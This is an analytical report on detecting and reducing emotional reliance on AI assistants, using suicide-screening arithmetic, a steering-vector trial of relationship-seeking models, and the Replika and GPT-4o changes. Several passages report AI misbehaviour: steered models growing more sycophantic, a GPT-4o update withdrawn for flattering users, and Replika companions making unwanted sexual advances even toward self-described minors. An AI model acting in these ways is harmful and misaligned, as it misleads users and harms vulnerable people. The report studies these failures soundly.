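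A model like this tends to flag people at their worst, so many would improve without any help. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) therefore compared flagged patients with people the model would have flagged before the programme began, and used patients just below the cut-off to adjust for other changes over time. After flagging, the probability of a recorded suicide attempt was 5 percentage points lower than expected. Patients also had fewer psychiatric admissions and completed slightly more appointments, and those without a recent safety plan were 8 points more likely to get one. The size of the effect on attempts is uncertain, because it was only 2 points before adjustment for age and sex, and the groups' attempt rates were already following different trends.

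The programme has not measurably reduced deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years. They estimated that suicide was 8% lower with the programme over the full period, but the confidence interval ran from 32% lower to 24% higher. They calculated that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year, so a modest benefit is still possible.

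Even a perfect treatment could not have prevented many deaths, because the programme reaches few people. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found that the model missed 98.1% of suicide deaths. This is an extreme example of Rose's point that most cases can come from the low-risk majority.

The best argument for the programme is that a call from a clinician could help many of the patients it flags, whether or not they would have died. Only about 0.28% of flagged veterans died by suicide within six months, so more than 99% of the flags were wrong as predictions of death. But these patients were unwell as a group, averaging at least 0.75 psychiatric admissions each in the six months before the model flagged them. A developer can't count on the same benefit, because a user like Ines has no comparable problem that the intervention could help with.

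### Guidance against rationing care by risk score

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidelines for England, tells staff not to use risk scales, or sort patients into low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or decide who gets treatment after self-harm. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* extends this to all mental health practitioners, who should instead talk with each patient about what makes them more or less safe and agree a plan. Spittal and colleagues similarly recommend assessment and aftercare for everyone treated in hospital for self-harm. This applies a population-wide strategy within a high-risk group, without a further test to divide the patients.

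NHS England says that about five people in contact with mental health services die by suicide each day in the UK, and that staff had rated four of the five as low or no risk at their last contact. The ratings could still be informative. Suppose staff rate 5% of patients as high risk and those patients account for 20% of deaths. They would be nearly five times as likely as the others to die by suicide, even though the others would account for 80% of deaths. Some high-risk patients may also survive because staff gave them more help after the rating. The figure is a better argument against withholding care from patients with low ratings, who account for most of the deaths, than against the ratings themselves.

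NHS England also argues that suicidal impulses can change within minutes, so a rating soon goes out of date. This matters less for emotional reliance, which usually develops over months. Seyedsalehi and colleagues object that the national guideline rested on a review of only two studies, but Spittal and colleagues looked at 53 studies and saw no reason to change the guideline.

### Smaller packs of paracetamol

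In September 1998 the UK limited packs of paracetamol to 16 tablets in ordinary shops and 32 in pharmacies. The limit applied to everyone, so nobody had to predict who might take an overdose. Many overdoses are impulsive, and a smaller pack limits how much a person has to hand. *Studies to evaluate the impact of the 1998 UK legislation* estimates that England and Wales had 765 fewer paracetamol deaths over the next 11 years, a reduction of 43%. That is about 70 a year in a population of more than 50 million, so over 700,000 people had to accept smaller packs for each death prevented in a year. This is Rose's prevention paradox again, but the burden on each person was only an occasional extra trip to the shop.

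Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, doubted that the law was responsible. They agreed that paracetamol deaths dropped from 8.8 per million people in 1997 to 5.3 in 2004. But deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants followed similar trends, which suggested that fatal drug poisoning was declining in general.

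Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied that these were poor comparisons because the law had restricted aspirin too, and doctors were switching patients to antidepressants less dangerous in overdose. They concluded that the law probably worked, though its effects were "far more modest than hoped", partly because shops did not always follow the rules. The evidence from Scotland is less favourable. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* notes that the benefits reported for England and Wales did not appear there, and *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses* puts Scottish hospital admissions at about 5,800 a year.

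Other restrictions had much larger effects. Buckley and Gunnell report that after British homes switched from coal gas to less toxic natural gas, deaths from gas poisoning fell by at least 80% between 1963 and 1971. In Sri Lanka, the total suicide rate halved over ten years as the government banned a few highly toxic pesticides. A population-wide measure can therefore work very well if it removes something that contributes to many deaths.

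Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, reduced paracetamol pack sizes from February 2025, including a cut from 20 tablets to 16 in supermarkets. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, a study of patients in New South Wales, supports the change to limit impulsive overdoses. It also says smaller packs are unlikely to stop people who have poisoned themselves from doing it again, and recommends aftercare for them.

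### The same arithmetic for emotional reliance

Suppose a developer screens one million users for emotional reliance. We assume a prevalence of 0.15%, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show possible signs of attachment. We also assume that the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. These accuracy figures are illustrative, and considerably better than those the suicide models achieved.

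Of the million users, 1,500 are emotionally reliant and 998,500 are not. The test flags 90% of the first number, which is 1,350 people, and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the second, which is 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are right, or about 12%. In general, if *p* is the prevalence,

positive predictive value = (*p* × sensitivity) / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)).

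When *p* is small, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. If the test found every reliant user, the share of correct flags would rise only from 12% to 13%. If specificity rose to 99.9% instead, false positives would fall to about 1,000 and 57% of flags would be right. Prevalence matters just as much. In a sample made up half of reliant users, about 99% of the original test's flags would be right, so a developer shouldn't judge the test on such a sample.

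The calculation is also a reason to be cautious about the 0.15% itself. A test with a specificity of 99.85% would flag about 0.15% of users even if none of them were reliant. Unless a developer knows the test's error rate very precisely and corrects for it, most of the users counted in an estimate this low could be false positives.

Screening only heavy users would help if reliance is more common among them. Suppose the top tenth by hours contains 1,000 of the 1,500 reliant users. The same test would flag 900 people correctly and 990 incorrectly, so nearly half of the flags would be correct. But it would miss 600 reliant users instead of 150. Its specificity might also be worse in this group, because people who talk for longer give a classifier more chances to make a mistake.

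In a footnote to its October 2025 figures, OpenAI describes the trade-off between positive predictive value and sensitivity, which it calls precision and recall. To get useful recall, the company writes, "we have to tolerate some false positives". Its example is a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would produce about 100 false positives for every sick person it found. Signs of attachment are 15 times as common as that disease, so the problem is less severe, but false positives can still easily outnumber correct flags. The number of false positives that is tolerable depends on what the company does to the people it flags.

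### Repeating the test every week

A developer would probably run its test continuously, which gives it more chances to find people it missed but also to flag others by mistake. At 99% specificity, if each week's errors are independent, a user who is never reliant has a 1 − 0.99⁵² chance, or about 41%, of being falsely flagged at least once in a year. That amounts to some 406,000 people. At 99.9% specificity, it would still be about 51,000. If flags never expired, most flagged accounts would soon belong to people like Ines.

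In practice the test would tend to wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as users who write romantic fiction with the assistant or often joke that it is their only friend. Suppose all the errors come from 5% of the non-reliant users, each of whom has a 20% chance of being wrongly flagged in any given week. The test still wrongly flags 9,985 people in the first week, but the total number of people ever wrongly flagged levels off at about 50,000.

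The total is much smaller, but these errors are harder to remove. The developer might act only when the test flags someone in at least three weeks out of four. This rule would leave about four false positives in any four-week period if errors were independent, but about 1,360 if they came from the 5%, roughly as many as the reliant users it found. It would also delay any help for Colin by at least two weeks.

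### When flagging is worth it

A 12% positive predictive value doesn't by itself make a test useless. Let *B* be the average benefit of acting on a correct flag, after subtracting any harm the action does to that person, and let *C* be the average cost of acting on a false one. Flagging does more good than harm when

true positives × *B* > false positives × *C*.

Dividing both sides shows that *B*/*C* must exceed the number of false positives per true positive. With 9,985 false positives and 1,350 true ones, the benefit of each correct flag must be more than 7.4 times the harm of each false one. The same rule applies to a measure for everyone, which is equivalent to flagging the whole population.

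| Assumed test, one million users | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right | *B*/*C* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% sensitivity, 95% specificity (as for suicide models) | 675 | 49,925 | 1.3% | 74 |
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 7.4 |
| 90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 1,350 | 999 | 57% | 0.74 |
| No test, same measure for everyone | 1,500 | 998,500 | 0.15% | 666 |

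Whether a test is worth using depends on what happens after a flag as well as on the test's accuracy. If a flagged user sees one sentence encouraging them to see a friend, Ines loses a few seconds, and Colin needs to gain very little for the ratio to pass 7.4. If flagged accounts are suspended for a month, the same test may do more harm than good. Health economists get similar results for suicide. In a simulation that Spittal and colleagues discuss, follow-up calls were cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged people would otherwise have attempted suicide, which means at most about 124 false positives for each correct flag. For a course of therapy, which costs more, the threshold was 1.7%, or about 58 false positives for each correct flag.

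A developer considering a looser threshold should apply the rule only to the additional people it would flag. Suppose a strict version of the test finds 900 reliant users with about 1,000 false positives, and loosening it gives the 1,350 and 9,985 above. Loosening adds 450 correct flags and nearly 9,000 wrong ones, so the ratio for those extra flags has to exceed about 20. A measure with a ratio of 10 would pass if the rule were applied to everyone flagged, but it would do better with the strict threshold.

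A population-wide measure can be worthwhile even at a ratio of 666, for several reasons. It may have almost no downside for ordinary users, like a smaller pack of tablets. It may also help people counted as unaffected in the calculation, such as someone who isn't reliant but would sleep better if the assistant stopped asking questions at midnight. And it may prevent new cases, whereas a test that looks for existing signs can't help people until those signs appear. If another 1,500 people would have become reliant during the year and the measure helps them as much as it helps the existing cases, the required ratio halves to about 332.

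### What a mistaken flag could cost

Applying the rule requires some idea of *C*, and most of what follows is supposition. The best evidence is about colder replies. In the 28-day trial, heavier users of the emotionally restrained voice fared worse than those who typed. So if a false flag made Ines's assistant more distant, the effect might be worse than mild disappointment. But nobody in the trial was flagged, so we can't learn from it how people react when an assistant they know suddenly changes.

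An unwanted referral probably does little harm the first time. Ines mentions that she cried at work, gets a list of therapists and rolls her eyes. The harm could grow if this happened every month. Clinics have a reason to limit these mistakes because each one uses staff time. An automated referral costs a developer almost nothing, and the user bears nearly all of the burden.

Losing a feature could be more serious. If the developer responds to a flag by switching off memory, a user who relies on it to keep track of a long project loses that help too. How much this harms users depends on what they use the feature for, which a classifier for emotional reliance may not measure.

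Flagging could plausibly stigmatize users, but this harm is harder to assess. NHS England advises staff not to describe patients as low, medium or high risk. People outside the company may never see a label on an account, but the user might feel humiliated to discover it, and a data breach could expose it.

Monitoring affects everyone the test examines, including people it never flags, so the rule should count it separately. If each of the million users minds the monitoring a hundredth as much as a false flag, the total is 10,000 times *C*, slightly more than the total for all the false flags, and the required ratio doubles from 7.4 to 14.8. People who don't know about the monitoring can't mind it in this sense, though they may reasonably object that the company should have told them.

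The harm most likely to undermine the whole strategy is that users stop disclosing how they feel. NHS England warns that fear of hospitalisation often stops people from admitting to suicidal feelings. A user who finds that talking about loneliness leads to a lecture or a lost feature may likewise stop mentioning it. That would make the test less sensitive over time, and Colin might learn what not to say sooner than Ines because he has more to lose. The effect could be far weaker here, because hospitalisation is much more frightening than anything an assistant can do.

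A developer could measure several of these harms directly. It could act on a random half of the flags for users who score near the threshold, then compare how openly the two groups talk to the assistant over the following months and ask both groups how often they see their friends.

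## A trial that made an AI seek or avoid a relationship with its users

A developer that changes its model for everyone doesn't have to worry about false positives, but it needs to know whether the change will make people less attached. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned ordinary British adults to use warmer or colder versions of the same model for a month.

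The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied what they call relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a model invites a bond with the user. This includes joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have had human experiences, confiding more as the conversations go on, and showing personal investment in the user.

### How a steering vector works

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it to the activations at one layer changes what the later layers compute, and therefore the reply, without retraining the model. If *h* is the activations and *v* is the steering vector, the model continues its calculation from

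*h* + *λv*

where *λ* (lambda) is a number the researchers choose. At *λ* = 1 they add the whole vector, and the model becomes much more relationship-seeking. At 0.5 they add half of it. At −1 they subtract it, which makes the model cold and formal, and at 0 they leave the model alone.

To find *v*, the team had language models write thousands of test cases, each with one reply in which the AI sought a relationship with the user and one in which it avoided one. They then used training to adjust *v* until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The method requires access to a model's internal calculations, so they used Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta had released for anyone to download.

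The researchers could have instructed a model to be friendly or distant, but users can undo an instruction. When simulated users asked instructed models to be less friendly partway through a conversation, the models' relationship-seeking scores fell by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale. Similar requests changed the scores of strongly steered models by less than 0.25 points. Llama without steering was about as easy to shift as the instructed models, so the trial's main comparison leaves out the unsteered model (*λ* = 0). A developer's new default might be just as easy to undo, since Colin could ask the assistant to talk to him like a close friend again.

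A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as *λ* rose and that its replies still made sense. But raising *λ* also increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at *λ* = −1.5 to 89% at *λ* = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but flattery may still explain some of its effects.

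### Four weeks of daily conversations

For the main trial, the researchers recruited a sample designed to match the UK's adult population (2,026 people in one version of the paper and 2,028 in another). They randomly assigned each person to one of five values of *λ*: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also randomised the topic of conversation (emotional topics, such as health and relationships, or British political issues) and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study.

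Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later. The researchers randomised the model's behaviour within this group too. They did not randomise who had one conversation and who had a month of them, so differences between the two groups are weaker evidence about the effect of repeated use.

Everyone in the main trial talked to the model roughly the same amount, unlike in the 28-day trial of ChatGPT. The differences between versions of the model therefore can't be due to some people talking for hours.

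### Attachment, appeal and wellbeing

The main comparison is between the two relationship-seeking versions (*λ* = 0.5 and 1) and the two relationship-avoiding ones (*λ* = −0.5 and −1). All outcomes in this table use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding, in points |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over ("separation distress") | +6.0 |
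| Feeling connected to and understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| How likeable the AI was | +7.4 |
| How engaging it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |

The model's behaviour therefore affected how attached people became, even in a general sample not selected for being at risk. The differences are modest, and "reliance" means something weaker here than emotional reliance. It combines wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and having used its information or advice, and someone could score highly on both without neglecting their friends.

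The topic of conversation affected reliance about three times as much as the model's behaviour did. People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Developers have much less control over what people want to talk about than over how warm their model is.

Memory had no detectable effect on most outcomes, which is some evidence against switching it off to reduce attachment. However, a month of ten-minute conversations gives a model far less to remember than Colin's late-night conversations do.

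After the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warmer versions had fallen and ratings of the colder ones had risen. A developer that asks users to rate a new, colder default after one conversation will therefore overestimate how much they will mind the loss of warmth later. The same bias can affect training, because developers often train models on people's ratings of single interactions.

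Sadness at the end of each week rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with more relationship-seeking models. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks went on. People who had used a relationship-seeking model for a month reported more interest in future AI companionship, but a single conversation with one made no detectable difference a month later.

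The warmer versions did not measurably improve wellbeing. Compared with the colder ones, they changed emotional health by −0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and social health by 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13). They improved people's mood immediately after talking by about 3 points out of 100, but this benefit also shrank. These results are fairly reassuring for a developer considering a cooler default, because ordinary users like Ines would probably lose some enjoyment but little else. They also give reason to doubt that the change would make ordinary users noticeably healthier or less lonely, at least within a month.

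People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.09 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. The emotional group finished about level with people who had only one emotional conversation, while the political group finished better off than people who had only one political conversation. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may be more a missed opportunity than a direct harm. That interpretation depends on the comparison with people who had only one conversation, which they did not randomise.

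### Small and large reductions in warmth

Attachment peaked at the moderate setting of *λ* = 0.5. Attachment, the model's appeal and people's interest in future companionship were all lower at *λ* = 1 than at 0.5. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people become wary when a machine shows too much emotion or claims to have lived a human life.

The team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking behaviour increased by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model behaved like Llama at a *λ* of about 0.27 (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.39). That is fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

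The effect of making a model less warm depends on where it starts. If a model behaves as though *λ* were 1, halving its warmth could make people more attached. Lowering a typical 2025 model from 0.27 towards 0 should reduce attachment if the peak is at 0.5. But the trial tested only five settings, half a unit apart, so the peak's location is only approximate. If it is nearer 0.3, the typical model is almost at the peak, where the curve is nearly flat, and a small reduction would have little effect. A reduction to −0.5 would be more likely to lower attachment, but people would also like the model less.

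A developer can't safely use this curve to choose a setting for its own product. An automated grader placed the other models on the scale by scoring their replies to 100 prompts, and two models with the same score could affect people differently. Llama-3.1-70B is also much less capable than current assistants. More generally, a developer should test several levels of warmth, because comparing only the current model with one cooler version could miss a peak between them.

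### Wanting the AI more while liking it less

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure of an experience, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a person with an addiction may want something more and more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this pattern. They used the daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was to estimate each participant's trend in liking, and the weekly question about sadness to estimate their trend in wanting. They then grouped participants by the direction of the two trends.

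| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The paper describes the 23.4% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency formation, which is not a clinical diagnosis. The sorting doesn't account for the size of each change, so this group includes anyone whose sadness rose by one point and whose enjoyment fell by one point. Wanting also rose for about two thirds of all participants, partly because the study was about to end. A separate analysis gives the idea more support, since the gap between the trends in wanting and liking was larger in the conditions most like AI companionship. Even so, the review that Dolan describes found that people's involvement with chatbots varies widely, and this group probably includes many people whose involvement is mild.

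To compare the versions of the model, the researchers calculated a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to be harmed:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk among exposed people − risk among unexposed people).

One version of the paper reports one additional person with the dependency profile for every 20 people given a relationship-seeking model rather than a relationship-avoiding one, and another version reports one for every 23. Among a million people, that would be 50,000 or about 43,000 additional people with the profile. For people who had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither, the two versions report one for every 12 and one for every 11. At one for every 11, the increase would be about 91,000 per million.

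The 43,000 extra cases can't all be emotionally reliant in the sense used here. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users, or 1,500 per million, show possible signs of attachment, and the extra cases alone would outnumber them by nearly 29 to one. Either the profile is far milder than what OpenAI counts or OpenAI misses many people, and the researchers' definition of the profile makes the first explanation more likely. "Harm" is also a strong word for the profile, because the trial found no effect of relationship-seeking on emotional or social health.

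The estimate is uncertain too. The researchers used one-sided tests, which check only whether a treatment increases the risk, not whether it reduces it. In the version that gives 20, the one-sided *p*-value was 0.012, which a two-sided test would roughly double to 0.024. Working backwards from that figure gives a plausible range from fewer than 10,000 additional people per million to more than 90,000. The separate result for emotional topics had a one-sided *p*-value of 0.037, so it would miss the usual 0.05 threshold under a two-sided test.

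A developer also can't expect to prevent 43,000 cases per million by adjusting a typical model. That figure compares models that seek a relationship with models that avoid one, and their average settings are 1.5 units of *λ* apart. Moving from 0.27 to 0 is less than a fifth of that distance. The comparison group for the figure of 11 also had a cold model and talked only about politics, which a company couldn't make its users do.

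### The cost of a cold model

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the AI. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% accepted, compared with 28% of those who had talked to the AI only once.

With the coldest model, at *λ* = −1, 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with between 2.0% and 3.5% at every other setting. Only 42% felt more positive, compared with at least 60% at the other settings. The group was small, so the 15.8% is probably only about 25 people, and the question was about their feelings towards the AI rather than their general wellbeing. Still, someone who brings real distress to a model and gets a curt, formal answer could plausibly take it badly.

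The moderately cold model, at −0.5, did not have this problem, so developers have reason to consider a moderate reduction before an extreme one. However, participants were paid to keep talking to whichever model they got, and many came to like the colder ones better over the month. Real users who are disappointed at first can leave before that happens.

### What the trial says about the heaviest users

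The trial shows that a model's default behaviour can change how attached ordinary people become. It provides much less evidence about people like Colin, because the sessions lasted 5–10 minutes and nobody could gradually start talking for four hours a night. Such short sessions also can't show whether a warmer model makes people talk for longer, as the engaging voice did in the 28-day trial. If warmth harms heavy users mainly by making them talk for longer, the trial would have missed most of the harm.

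People who already used AI heavily scored 11 points higher on both reliance and separation distress than people who had rarely or never used it, and 20 points higher on interest in future companionship. The gap was even larger, often over 15 points, between those who began the study in favour of relationship-seeking AI and those who were sceptical. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports a similar result from the 28-day trial, where participants who began with more trust in the chatbot and more social attraction to it ended up more dependent.

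Those differences show who became more attached overall, but not whose attachment would fall most if a developer made the model less warm. To examine that, Kirk and colleagues tested whether combining a relationship-seeking model with emotional topics affected some kinds of people more than others. None of the 104 tests was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Taken at face value, this fits the assumption behind the bell-curve calculation for blood pressure, which here would mean that a change for everyone moves heavy and light users by the same amount.

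But the trial could easily have missed a real difference. It takes about four times as many people to detect a difference in effect between two halves of a sample as to detect an effect of the same size in the whole sample, and very heavy users are far fewer than half. Only 4% of participants, about 80 people, said they already used AI every day for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Only about 16 of them would have had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional topics. Also, "heavy users" in the paper means people who use AI often for any purpose, not just for emotional support.

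A later study, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The two-week group met more people in person, spent more time socialising and became slightly less lonely than the one-day group. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they started using AI again. This is better evidence that using an assistant can itself displace human contact than the correlations in the 28-day trial.

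However, 84% of these participants mainly used AI for productivity, and some described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the assistant. Some of the lost contact with other people may therefore be unrelated to the assistant's warmth, and making the assistant less warm by default would not restore it. The results also don't show how someone who depends on an assistant for company would cope with two weeks without it.

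*Beyond Her* (2026) looks more closely at vulnerable users of role-play companions. Nearly 44% of them had lower and less stable moods during and after use. Among people with mild distress, the benefits mostly lasted only for the same day, and their mood then got worse. Vulnerable people may therefore need separate attention, but developers can't infer from these mood changes whether a less warm companion would have left them better off.

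A large AI company could answer the question about heavy users by randomly assigning people to its current default model or a cooler one. Among one million users, the top 1% by time spent on personal conversations would include about 5,000 people with each default, compared with about 16 in the British trial. The company would need to rank users before the change, because otherwise those who cut back in response to the new model would drop out of the top 1%.

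## Changing the model for everyone: Replika, GPT-4o and GPT-5

In the British trial, each participant kept the same version of the model throughout, so nobody lost an assistant they already knew. When a company changes its default, the change affects people who may have used the old version for months or years. Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, made such a change in 2023, and OpenAI has made several since. There is good evidence that sudden changes upset attached users, but hardly any on whether those users were better or worse off a year later.

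### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Replika offers its users an artificial friend or partner. Until early 2023, subscribers could also exchange sexual messages with their companions. On 3 February that year, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka strengthened its age checks, but it also removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that used to respond to sexual messages in kind now bluntly changed the subject. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to their original companions.

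The company had reason to restrict the feature. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of users' complaints about Replika, describes companions that made unwanted sexual advances and continued after users said they were minors. Removing the feature protected these users but also took it away from those who valued it.

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues used software to classify 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote on Replika forums in January and February 2023.

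| | Before the removal | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level for nearly a month. It did not rise similarly at that time of year in 2022, or after a different update in June 2023, so the removal probably caused the increase. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that the software had classed as sad. In 60 of them, users attributed their sadness to changes in their companion, and 40 described having lost it altogether.

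These figures show that some people were badly affected, but not how many. Even if a different person wrote each of the 63 posts about mental health, those people would be less than 2% of everyone who posted. The researchers found those posts by searching for phrases such as "I feel alone", which can mean many things. But someone in real trouble may not have posted. Forum moderators took the danger seriously enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines.

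Replika users mourned more than the loss of sexual content. According to *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026), they also grieved when an update in December 2020 wiped their history with their companions. De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments in which users of companion apps imagined an update. Those told that their companion had become cold scored 50.6 out of 100 on a measure of mourning, compared with 8.5 for those told that nothing had changed. In another experiment, even an update that only improved the companion's grasp of language raised the score from 13.9 to 21.4. People may misjudge how they would react to a real update, but the results suggest that attached users mourn any noticeable change to some degree, and a loss of warmth much more.

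### The withdrawal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support and posts about feeling attached to it both began to rise around the time of that release. The researchers do not claim that GPT-4o caused the rise, and OpenAI also introduced memory and a new voice mode within a few months of the release. Still, comparing the same forum before and after a new default can reveal an effect that comparing users with each other would miss, as in Rose's smoking example. The researchers calculate that their monitoring method could have detected the trend by October 2024.

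In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter users too heavily. Any change made for everyone carries this risk. A mistake in the default reaches hundreds of millions of people at once, though the company can correct it for all of them just as quickly.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and stopped letting users choose the older model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes complaints that the new model had forgotten users' rapport with the old one and could not follow the private language they had developed. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, though only paying subscribers got GPT-4o back. In October, Sam Altman promised an optional personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o.

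OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice of the second removal. It announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did (OpenAI, 2026). The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, that newer models had improved in personality, and that users could now pick a friendlier style or adjust the assistant's warmth.

OpenAI did not say how many users the 0.1% was based on. If it was based on the more than 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025, it would be over 800,000 people. Most people could not choose GPT-4o, because only subscribers had access to it. If one user in twenty had access, for example, then 2% of those who could choose it did. Many may have preferred it for writing fiction, so the figure does not measure attachment.

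### Who complained about losing GPT-4o

Dai and colleagues studied 4,898 posts from the week after GPT-5's launch. Of these, 1,332 complained about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 406 of the complaints, or 30.5%, involved emotional engagement. An OpenAI study had found that only about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or other social or emotional matters. Dai and colleagues take the gap as some evidence that emotional use matters more to people than its frequency suggests.

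The two percentages are not directly comparable, because one is a share of complaints on a forum and the other is a share of all messages. Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population, and people tend to post about things they feel strongly about. The 406 posts also include criticism of emotional limits on the model, which someone could write without being attached to it. We can be fairly confident that a small part of ChatGPT's use accounted for a large part of the protest, but we can't conclude that emotional users were sixteen times as likely to be harmed.

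People who wanted company seem to have been more sensitive to changes in the model than people who wanted help with their mental health. Over the full three years, 6.6% of posts about companionship mentioned a recent decline in quality, compared with 3.0% of all posts and 1.0% of posts about therapy. This may be because someone who thinks of the assistant as a friend loses that friend when the model changes, while someone who uses it to get through a panic attack can accept any model that helps.

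Much of the anger over the loss of GPT-4o had causes other than emotional attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and finds signs of a relationship with the model in 402 (about 27%). Other users had spent months adapting their work to the model and objected to losing it without notice. A developer that made its model less warm but kept its other abilities would probably face a smaller protest than OpenAI did.

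Some reactions were still intense. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote of the old model, "That bond is gone. I cried all morning." None of these studies measured how such users felt months later.

### The update of 3 October 2025

After launching a new model in August, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, retraining it specifically to respond better to signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thinking and emotional reliance. The company published three results for emotional reliance.

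First, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the update, used an automated grader to score replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% for the August version to 97.6% for the updated one. Second, OpenAI estimated that undesired replies in real conversations of this kind had fallen by about 80%. Third, clinicians compared 507 replies and found 42% fewer undesired ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

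The clinicians found a much smaller improvement than the automated evaluation, in which undesired replies fell by about 95%. This is surprising because OpenAI had already said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. The clinicians may have seen different conversations, or they may have been stricter than the automated grader. They also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time across the three areas, so the model had no single standard to meet. For the 80% figure, OpenAI did not publish the rate of undesired replies before or after the update, so we can't tell how many remained.

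All three results measure what the model writes, not whether anyone became less dependent. Suppose Colin tells the assistant that he prefers it to his friends, and it encourages him to ring one of them. The grader would count that reply as a success even if Colin ignored it and came back the next night. To find out whether the update helped him, OpenAI would have to ask him about his life over several months, and ask the same of similar users who still had the old model.

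The update is a clear case of a conversation-triggered response. Everyone received the retrained model, but a user sees the new kind of reply only after writing something the model treats as a sign of reliance. Ines could complain about her manager for years without noticing a difference.

The approach depends on the model recognising those signs late in a long conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI said its safeguards sometimes became less reliable as a conversation went on, because parts of the safety training could degrade. By October it reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, but that test covered suicide and self-harm. A model trained on short exchanges is most likely to fail in long conversations like Colin's, which last four hours.

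### Later test results

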